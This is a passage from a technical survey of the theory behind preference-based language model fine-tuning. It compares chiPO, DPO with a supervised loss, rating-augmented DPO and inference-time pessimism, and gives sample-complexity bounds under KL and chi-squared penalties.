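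$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_+^i\mid s^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+^i\mid s^i)}\right)-\beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a_-^i\mid s^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_-^i\mid s^i)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The clipping limits each estimated reward difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The only other change from DPO is that $\phi(z)$ replaces $\log z$.

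This change penalizes large density ratios more heavily. In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy that gives C 99% of the time now corresponds to a reward difference of about 50 between C and A, so a class with rewards between 0 and 1 excludes it. More generally, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most order $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty.

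Suppose a response has a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ and an estimated reward that is too high by 1, while all other responses have the same reward and correct estimates. The table shows how often the penalized policies give the overestimated response.

| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.0096% |

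Using the same $\beta$ in both columns favours the mixed penalty, since that penalty also holds back good responses more strongly. Comparing the methods at their own best $\beta$ is fairer. In the two-prompt construction with 10,000 comparisons and the wrong MLE, the mixed penalty then loses about 0.0013, a tenth of the loss under the KL penalty.

### The guarantee for chiPO

The theorem makes two assumptions. The policy class must contain the policy that is optimal for the mixed penalty under the true reward. And for every policy in the class, the reward differences that $\beta\phi$ assigns must lie between $-V$ and $V$, for some $V\ge R\ge1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy then satisfies, for all comparators $\pi$ at once,

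$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C^\pi+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The first term is the estimation error at the comparator, the second comes from penalizing the comparator, and the third is the remaining overestimate at the learned policy. The best $\beta$ for a given comparator makes the second and third terms about as large as the first, so the required sample size is proportional to $C^\pi$. The guarantee relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences.

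Choosing $\beta$ this way requires knowing $C^\pi$. Without it, one can set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the loss then grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root. For a comparator with $C^\pi=100$, this can mean needing 100 times as much data. For policies derived from a reward class, a single $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparators, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that $\beta$ from data.

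The theorem shows how the loss scales with coverage and sample size, but its constants are too large for planning a dataset. With $R=1$, $V=2$, a class of a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and $C^\pi=10.1$, the printed bound requires about 17 billion comparisons to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

Part of this comes from the sample size's factor of $e^{4R}$, which is about 485 million at $R=5$. The true reward differences never exceed $R$, and using this fact in the step from choice probabilities to rewards reduces the factor to $e^{2R}$, or about 22,000.

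The second assumption limits every density ratio in the class to about $V/\beta$, which could be seen as bringing back all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that imposing this limit on the class loses nothing, because the optimal policy for the mixed penalty satisfies such a limit anyway. A proof that used only the limit would also give a weaker result. For fixed $R$ and $C^\pi$, the loss would be of order $\sqrt{1/(\beta n)}+\beta$. With the best $\beta$, it would shrink like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

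### Why pessimism survives the rewriting

The chiPO objective contains no explicit penalty, so it isn't obvious that the learned policy is pessimistic. The proof depends on a lemma about policies and the rewards they imply. For any policy $\hat\pi$ in the class, define

$$\hat r(s,a)=\beta\phi\left(\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right).$$

Then $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized objective for the reward $\hat r$, because the objective is concave and its derivative with respect to the probability of a response, $\hat r(s,a)-\beta\phi(z)$, is zero for every response when the policy is $\hat\pi$. The learned policy is thus the pessimistic choice for its own implied reward, even when training has fitted that reward imperfectly.

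The maximum likelihood step makes $\hat r$ accurate on average under the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square error after centring at each prompt, and suppose for simplicity that clipping plays no role. Write $D$ and $K$ for the comparator's chi-squared and KL divergences and $\hat D$ for the learned policy's chi-squared divergence. Because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized value,

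$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{2D}+\beta(D+K)}_{\text{underestimate at the comparator}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\hat D}-\beta\hat D}_{\text{overestimate at the learned policy}}.$$

The inequality above for the chi-squared penalty bounds the overestimate by $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, regardless of the learned policy's coverage. Every DPO policy also maximizes its own penalized objective, but the penalty in that objective is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, which can be far too small to cancel $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\hat D}$.

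The printed proof uses $K\le D$, which is false under the paper's definition of the chi-squared divergence. For a policy that always gives the same response, one with reference probability $\tfrac12$, $K$ is 0.69 and $D$ is 0.5. The correct bound, $K\le2D$, appears elsewhere in the paper. Using it changes a constant but not the rate.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that fits an explicit reward model and then optimizes the policy against it with a chi-squared penalty, for instance with PPO. This version doesn't need the assumption about $V$, because it is easy to limit the range of an explicit reward. Instead, it replaces the density ratio in the penalty by

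$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+\eta\,\pi(a\mid s)},$$

which never exceeds $1/\eta$. Without this cap, a few prompts with enormous ratios could make the penalty hard to estimate from a sample. The method also needs a set of prompts for the policy optimization step, but these need no labels and are therefore cheap to collect.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared chiPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries. They started from Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model already fine-tuned on written summaries, and trained on about 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives each model's win rate as a percentage, with standard errors over three runs.

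| $\beta$ | Epochs | chiPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

An epoch is one pass through the data. The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the two methods perform about equally well there. With a weak penalty or long training, DPO's win rate collapses and chiPO does better. So in practice chiPO is less sensitive to a bad choice of settings, but the table doesn't show that it beats well-tuned DPO.

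The experiment is also not a clean test of the chi-squared penalty. Large density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used the more general link function $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$ with some clipping, and searched over $\alpha\in\{\tfrac14,1\}$ and $\gamma\in\{0.1,1\}$. DPO had no comparable extra parameters to tune. The appendix lists the chosen values of $\alpha$ as 1.25 and 2.00, which are apparently values of $1+\alpha$. If so, five of the six settings used $z^{1/4}$ in place of $z$. At a density ratio of 100,000, $z^{1/4}$ is about 18, much closer to the logarithm, 11.5, than to the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues note that this weaker penalty also has a guarantee under single-policy coverage, but with a slower rate.

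### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and makes the reward pessimistic. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a worst-case objective similar to the ones for general reward classes:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

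where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels and $\alpha$ is a weight. According to Huang and colleagues, this max-min objective has a guarantee under single-policy coverage for general reward classes. It is hard to optimize directly, so the next step swaps the maximum and the minimum.

After the swap, the best policy for each reward $r$ has the closed form from before. Call it $\pi_r$. Substituting it gives

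$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Minimizing over $r$ therefore amounts to maximizing the DPO objective plus $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. The added term is the standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective, which is higher when the policy assigns more probability to the reference policy's responses. It is simple to implement and directly counteracts the shift towards unseen responses.

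The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove their guarantee for DPO with the SFT loss under this condition. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, prove a similar guarantee for linear rewards, which form a convex class. The rewards that a neural network can represent generally do not.

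The two-prompt construction shows what can go wrong without convexity. When neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data, the two reward functions fit the labels equally well. Their policies are mirror images of each other, so their SFT losses are also equal. Whatever the value of $\alpha$, the method may choose the wrong reward function, and its loss is the same as DPO's.

The order of the maximum and minimum matters here because the max-min policy must do well under both reward functions, so it can't rely on either $a_1$ or $a_2$ being the good response. After the swap, the method chooses one reward function and then optimizes the policy for it.

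Adding the average of the two functions to the class prevents the failure in this example. Under the average, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have reward $\tfrac12$ at the second prompt, no better than $a_0$. The average fits the labels as well as the two original functions do, and its SFT loss is lower because its policy moves less probability away from the reference policy's usual responses. For small $\beta$, the resulting policy chooses among $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ in proportion to their reference probabilities. Its average true reward at that prompt is $\tfrac12$, the same as the comparator's.

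Huang and colleagues conclude that the SFT loss is not sufficient to prevent overoptimization. This is true of guarantees that must hold for all reward classes, but the counterexample uses a class of only two functions, chosen so that the class doesn't contain their average. Neural networks are far more flexible, so they need not fail in this way even though they don't form an exactly convex class.

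### Adding ratings to comparisons

Viano and colleagues improve the reward estimate instead of the penalty. In addition to the labels, their dataset contains a rating gap $g^i$ for each pair, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. Let $\Delta^i$ be the difference of log density ratios in the DPO objective. Their first algorithm, RDPO, minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta^i-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g^i\right),$$

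where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. It comes from adding the rating, multiplied by $\beta/\beta_1$, to the reward in the KL-penalized objective. The second algorithm, ML-RDPO, treats the gaps as normally distributed measurements with variance $\nu$ and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta^i)+\frac{(g^i-\beta\Delta^i)^2}{2\nu}\right].$$

The main theoretical claim is that accurate ratings remove the exponential dependence on the reward range, and that some error in the ratings is tolerable. The squared rating term shows how this is possible. Comparison labels contain little information about the size of a large reward difference. At a difference of 10, the curvature of the comparison loss is about 0.000045, while the curvature of the rating term is $1/\nu$ everywhere. With $\nu=1$, one rating gap is as informative at that difference as about 22,000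 comparisons.

ML-RDPO assumes that ratings and labels are independent given the responses. This assumption fails if a dataset's labels were computed from its ratings, because the method then counts the same information twice. RDPO makes no statistical assumption about the ratings but needs a rating gap for every comparison, whereas ML-RDPO can use ratings and labels for different responses.

In experiments with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, Viano and colleagues report that RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models on the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard benchmarks. ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO and of methods that use only ratings.

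Ratings reduce $\varepsilon$ but leave the density ratios unchanged. Ratings that exist only for recorded responses contain no direct information about responses missing from the data. Viano and colleagues note that one can derive versions of RDPO with other divergences, including chi-squared, which would combine better estimates with a stronger penalty.

### Pessimism when sampling responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the system samples $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The density ratio is at most $N$, because a response with reference probability $p$ appears among the $N$ samples with probability at most $Np$.

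This is a useful safeguard when $N$ is small. An overvalued response with a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ appears among the samples about 0.01% of the time with $N=100$ and 9.5% of the time with $N=100{,}000$. With ten million samples, the system returns it almost every time, so drawing more samples eventually makes the output worse.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues, replaces best-of-$N$ with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the policy that is optimal for a chi-squared penalty. This policy has a simple form:

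$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(s,a)-\lambda(s)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with an estimated reward below $\lambda(s)$ get probability zero. Above it, the density ratio rises linearly with the estimated reward, where a KL penalty would make it rise exponentially.

Rejection sampling can produce responses from this policy. The system estimates $\lambda(s)$ from a batch of samples, then draws responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, with an acceptance probability proportional to the density ratio. The ratio is at most $1+R/\beta$, so with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ this takes about 21 draws on average. The overvalued response then has a probability of at most 0.0021%, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that limit because it depends on $\beta$.

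## Faster rates when the objective includes the regularizer

So far the KL penalty has only been a means to higher true reward. A developer may also want the policy to stay near the reference policy for its own sake, for example to keep its responses fluent and varied. The measure of success is then the penalized objective with the true reward in it:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^\star(s,a)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

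Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again both the policy that generated the data and the one that training stays near. The best policy under this objective is $\pi_\beta^\star\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r^\star/\beta}$, and the regularized loss of a learned policy is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)=J_\beta(\pi_\beta^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi).$$

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also target $\pi_\beta^\star$ in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, because, they argue, maximizing reward alone can hide undesirable behaviour such as model collapse.

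When loss is measured with the regularized objective, the number of samples needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ can grow like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. A small error in the reward does little harm because it shifts only a little probability between responses under the regularized optimum $\pi_\beta^\star$. Without the regularizer, the optimal policy switches abruptly from one response to another when their rewards cross.

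### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Solving the formula for $\pi_\beta^\star$ for the reward and substituting it into $J_\beta$ gives an exact expression for the loss:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta^\star).$$

Suppose that the learner uses an estimate $\hat r$ and outputs $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r^\star$ be the error, and let $\pi_t\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r^\star+t\Delta)/\beta}$ be the policies that lead from the target at $t=0$ to the learned policy at $t=1$. At each prompt, the derivative of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\beta^\star)$ with respect to $t$ is $t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta)/\beta^2$. Integrating gives

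$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}(\Delta)\big]\,dt\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\max_{0\le t\le1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}(\Delta)\big].$$

Zhao and colleagues use a slightly looser version that replaces the variance of $\Delta$ with its mean square. The variance is convenient for comparison data because it doesn't depend on the unknown offset at each prompt.

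Suppose two responses have equal reference probability and a true reward gap of 0.05, and the estimated gap has the same size but the opposite sign. The greedy policy then loses 0.05 in true reward, while the regularized loss with $\beta=0.5$ is 0.0025. If both the gap and the error are ten times smaller, the greedy policy's loss falls to 0.005 and the regularized loss to 0.000025.

The mean squared error of a reward estimate typically shrinks like $1/n$, so the regularized loss shrinks like $1/(\beta n)$. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ then requires on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, which is fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ only if $\varepsilon<\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$ and a target loss of 0.1, the faster rate does not reduce the number of samples needed.

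### Pessimism under single-policy coverage

The bound contains the error under every policy $\pi_t$ on the path, and some of these policies may be badly covered. Earlier work by Heyang Zhao and colleagues obtained the $1/\varepsilon$ rate by assuming all-policy coverage. The usual argument for lower confidence bounds avoids that assumption but gives the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, because the two KL terms cancel and leave only $\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta^\star}[r^\star-\hat r]$, which is linear in the error.

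Zhao and colleagues get both benefits at once with an algorithm called KL-PCB. It fits a reward $\bar r$ by least squares to observed rewards, subtracts a penalty, and outputs the KL-penalized policy for the result:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-b\,D(s,a),\qquad b^2\approx\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the measure of coverage defined earlier for reward classes. With high probability, the penalty makes $\Delta\le0$ everywhere. The derivative of the mean squared error along the path is then

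$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^3]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta]\Big]\le0,$$

because a variable that is never positive cannot be positively correlated with its own square. Moving along the path takes probability away from the responses that the estimate undervalues most, and these are also the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore largest at $t=0$, under the target policy, and

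$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta^\star}[\Delta^2]\le\frac{2b^2}{\beta}D_\star^2,$$

where $D_\star^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta^\star}[D^2(s,a)]$ is the single-policy coefficient of the target. For small $\varepsilon$, on the order of $D_\star^2\log|\mathcal R|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples are enough. This was the first $1/\varepsilon$ bound for the KL-penalized objective under single-policy coverage. Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to Bradley-Terry comparisons, with similar rates.

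They also prove that the required sample size must grow in proportion to coverage, measured by $C_\star$, the worst-case density ratio of $\pi_\beta^\star$. In their construction, each of $S$ prompts has two responses, and the reference policy gives the second with probability $1/C$. The second response's reward is higher by $\beta\log(C-1)\pm\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. For $\beta=0.05$ and $C=100$, this gap is $0.23\pm\delta$, which raises the second response's probability from 1% under the reference policy to about 50% under the target policy.

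Only about $n/(SC)$ samples per prompt contain the second response, so a learner can't reliably determine the sign if $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{SC/n}$. Getting it wrong costs about $\delta^2/\beta$ when $\delta$ is smaller than $\beta$, and about $\delta$ otherwise. For small $\varepsilon$, every algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}C\log|\mathcal R|$$

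samples on some problem with $C_\star\le C$. The theorem covers $\beta<0.36$ and $2<C\le e^{1/(4\beta)}$. Some upper limit on $C$ is unavoidable because the target's density ratio never exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The two bounds have the same dependence on $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, but one contains $D_\star^2$ and the other $C_\star$. Either can be much larger than the other, as in the earlier examples. When shared features make $D_\star^2$ smaller, KL-PCB needs less data than the amount given by the lower bound. The two results are consistent because the lower bound only establishes that hard problems exist.

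### A nearly complete answer for unrelated rewards

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this gap for $S$ prompts and $A$ responses with unrelated rewards. They replace the penalty based on the reward class with one based on counts, $\sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times that response $a$ to prompt $s$ appears in the data. Since $N(s,a)$ is about $n\rho(s)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$, the average squared penalty under the target is of order

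$$\frac1n\sum_{s,a}\frac{\pi_\beta^\star(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\le\frac{SAC_\star}{n},$$

up to logarithms. The general bound with $D_\star^2\log|\mathcal R|$ could be as large as $S^2A^2C_\star/n$, because its penalty has to allow for errors in the whole reward class at once. For ten prompts with ten responses each, this is a difference of up to 100 times in the sample size.

The quadratic argument gives a loss of order $SAC_\star/(\beta n)$, and the linear one gives $\sqrt{SAC_\star/n}$. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the smaller of the two, up to logarithms, under both strong and weak regularization. The two rates are equal at $\beta=\sqrt{SAC_\star/n}$, and the quadratic one is smaller when $\beta$ is larger than this. For example, if $SAC_\star=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, then ignoring logarithms, the loss is about 0.02 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 0.1 for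 $\beta=0.1$. It stays at about 0.1 for any smaller $\beta$ if $SAC_\star$ stays the same.

The earlier guarantee for true reward contained only the logarithm of the number of arms. The factor $A$ appears here because the target can spread its probability over many good responses. If ten equally good responses each have a reference probability of 1% and the target gives each of them 10% of the time, its density ratio is only 10, while a policy that always gives one of them has a ratio of 100. $C_\star$ can therefore be small even when each good response is rare in the data.

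### Other penalties

The KL divergence is one of a family of divergences of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Write $z(s,a)$ for the density ratio of the policy that is optimal under the true reward and the chosen penalty. A second-order expansion shows that, for small errors, the loss is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\Delta^2}{f''(z)}\right].$$

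More curvature at large density ratios thus reduces sensitivity to errors on rare responses. The table shows the result for three penalties. The last column assumes unrelated rewards, a squared error proportional to $1/N(s,a)$, and density ratios of at most $C_\star$.

| Penalty | $f(z)$ | $f''(z)$ | Weight on the squared error | Data for a loss of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$ | $1$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
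| KL | $z\log z$ | $1/z$ | $z\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $SAC_\star/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log z$ | $1/z^2$ | $z^2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $SAC_\star^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

With the chi-squared penalty, the guarantee does not depend on coverage at all. Zhao and colleagues prove this for every $f$-divergence penalty whose $f$ is $\alpha$-strongly convex, meaning that $f''\ge\alpha>0$. Their algorithm fits the reward by least squares and optimizes the policy for that reward without pessimism.

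A short argument explains the result. Let $m$ be the mean squared error of $\hat r$ under the reference policy, after centring at each prompt. Let $\pi^\star_f$ be the best policy for the true reward and this penalty, and let $x^2$ be the mean squared difference between the density ratios of $\pi^\star_f$ and $\hat\pi$. Under the estimated reward, $\hat\pi$ is optimal, and strong convexity makes $\pi^\star_f$ worse by at least $\alpha\beta x^2/2$. Switching to the true reward can help $\pi^\star_f$ relative to $\hat\pi$ by at most $x\sqrt m$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The loss is therefore at most

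$$x\sqrt m-\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}x^2\;\le\;\frac{m}{2\alpha\beta}.$$

This requires on the order of $\log|\mathcal R|/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, and Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The mixed penalty used in chiPO has $f''(z)=1+1/z$, so the argument also applies to it.

They tested this contrast in simulations with observed rewards. In a linear bandit with 100 arms and 20 features, the regularized loss under the KL penalty differed consistently between data-generating policies with different coverage. Under the chi-squared penalty, the losses were very close once the sample was large. They also turned the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST into a bandit with images as states and the ten digits as actions. Changing the data-generating policy there made a considerable difference in small samples under the KL penalty, but the difference disappeared as the sample grew. Under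 the chi-squared penalty, it disappeared at a smaller sample size.

Several recent fine-tuning methods use the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which reverses the two arguments. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the first $1/\varepsilon$ bounds for this penalty, again with a pessimistic reward estimate. The best earlier bound was of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For unrelated rewards, the paper's sample size is of order $SAC_\star^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, as in the table, and its lower bound is of order $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so it is not known whether the factor $C_\star^2$ is necessary. As with the ordinary KL penalty, the slow rate returns when regularization is weak.

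The optimal policy under the forward KL penalty is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\lambda(s)-r^\star(s,a)},$$

where $\lambda(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty mainly prevents the policy from abandoning responses that the reference policy gives, and it does little to stop the policy from adding rare ones. Suppose that a response has a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ and a reward 1 higher than all the others. With $\beta=0.5$, the ordinary KL penalty allows it a probability of 0.0007%, but the forward KL penalty allows about 50%. The penalty even stays finite for responses that the reference policy never gives. The theory therefore assumes that every response has a positive reference probability, though this probability can be arbitrarily small.

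### A lower bound for every offline preference method

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO and any other method that learns only from comparisons of pairs sampled from the reference policy. Their construction has one prompt and $d+1$ responses. The reference policy gives one common response with probability $1-p$ and each of the $d$ others with probability $p/d$, where $p=d\,e^{1-R}$. Here $R$ limits how far the target can be from the reference policy, measured by the total change in the log-weights of the responses.

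Every possible target is nearly uniform over all the responses, so reaching it requires undoing the reference policy's preference for the common response. The targets differ only slightly, since each makes half of the rare responses a little more probable and the other half a little less. For $d=10$ and $R=10$, the reference policy produces each rare response about 0.012% of the time, and only about 25 of 10,000 comparisons include a rare response.

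There are exponentially many such targets, and the learner has to tell them apart from the few comparisons that contain a rare response. Suppose that the log-weights of the rare responses differ from their average by $\tau$. With $\beta=1$, as in the proof, $n$ comparisons contain at most on the order of $np\tau^2$ units of information about the target, while identifying it takes on the order of $d$. A value of $\tau^2$ around $d/(np)$ therefore defeats every learner. This gives the lower bounds

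$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_1\gtrsim d\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{loc}}}{n}},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta^\star\,\|\,\hat\pi)\gtrsim\frac{C_{\mathrm{loc}}}{n},$$

once $n$ is at least about $d^2C_{\mathrm{loc}}$. Here $\theta$ is the vector of log-weights, and $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $R$ of it. In this construction it is of order $d/p$, or $e^R$.

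Kim and colleagues summarize the result as a sample size of $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the parameters. The KL divergence is roughly the square of that error, so for a divergence of $\varepsilon$ the bound on the sample size is $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/\varepsilon$, which is the fast rate. Repeating the argument with a general $\beta$ gives a loss of order $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/(\beta n)$ in units of reward, which agrees with the results for observed rewards.

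The second bound's factor of $d$ is inside $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$. The target's density ratio is only about $1/p$, so the bound is $d$ times the density ratio divided by $n$, the same form that Ji and colleagues found for a single prompt. If one measures the distance $R$ with a norm other than the sum of absolute changes, the worst reference policy makes only one response extremely rare, and having many responses no longer makes the problem harder.

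### When greedy estimates are enough

With a strongly convex penalty such as chi-squared, a greedy estimate is always enough for the regularized objective. With the KL penalty, whether a greedy estimate is enough depends on the penalty's strength and how well the data cover the responses.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy on the path from the target to the learned policy has a density ratio of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The quadratic bound then gives

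$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{2\beta}\,m$$

for the ordinary estimate, with no pessimism. Ji and colleagues attribute a guarantee of this form for preference data to Wu and colleagues (2025). The exponential factor is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$, where pessimism could hardly improve on it. For $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000, and for $\beta=0.05$ about 485 million.

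The factor reflects a real increase in loss, not only a weakness of the proof. In the earlier example, all responses are equally good, but one with a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ has its reward overestimated by 1. The mean squared error $m$ is only about $10^{-6}$, but as $\beta$ falls, the policy gives the overestimated response more often and the regularized loss rises.

| $\beta$ | Regularized loss |
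|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00012 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 |

The loss in true reward is zero in every row, so the regularized loss comes entirely from moving away from the reference policy for no benefit.

A greedy estimate also suffices if its error is at most $\beta$ for every response. The probabilities along the path then never exceed $e^2\approx7.4$ times those under the target, so the greedy policy's loss is at most $e^2C_\star m/(2\beta)$. This bound depends on coverage in the same way as the pessimistic guarantee. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, meeting the condition requires on the order of $1/\beta^2$ samples of each response, regardless of $\varepsilon$. Poor coverage of other responses therefore only delays the fast rate, but the delay can be long. With $\beta=0.1$, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-6}$ requires a dataset of about 100 million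 entries.

If the data cover all responses equally, a greedy rule can be nearly optimal even when measured by true reward. Ji and colleagues consider $A$ arms, $K$ of them suboptimal, with uniform sampling. The greedy rule, which chooses the arm with the highest average reward, has a worst-case loss of order $K/\sqrt{An}$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) is about the practical success of greedy methods. One explanation for that success applies only online. Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, obtains labels for them and retrains, without pessimism or deliberate exploration. A first batch of about $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ comparisons moves the policy close enough to the target that its next responses are more informative.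 If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, reaching a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}+C_{\mathrm{loc}}\log\frac R\varepsilon$$

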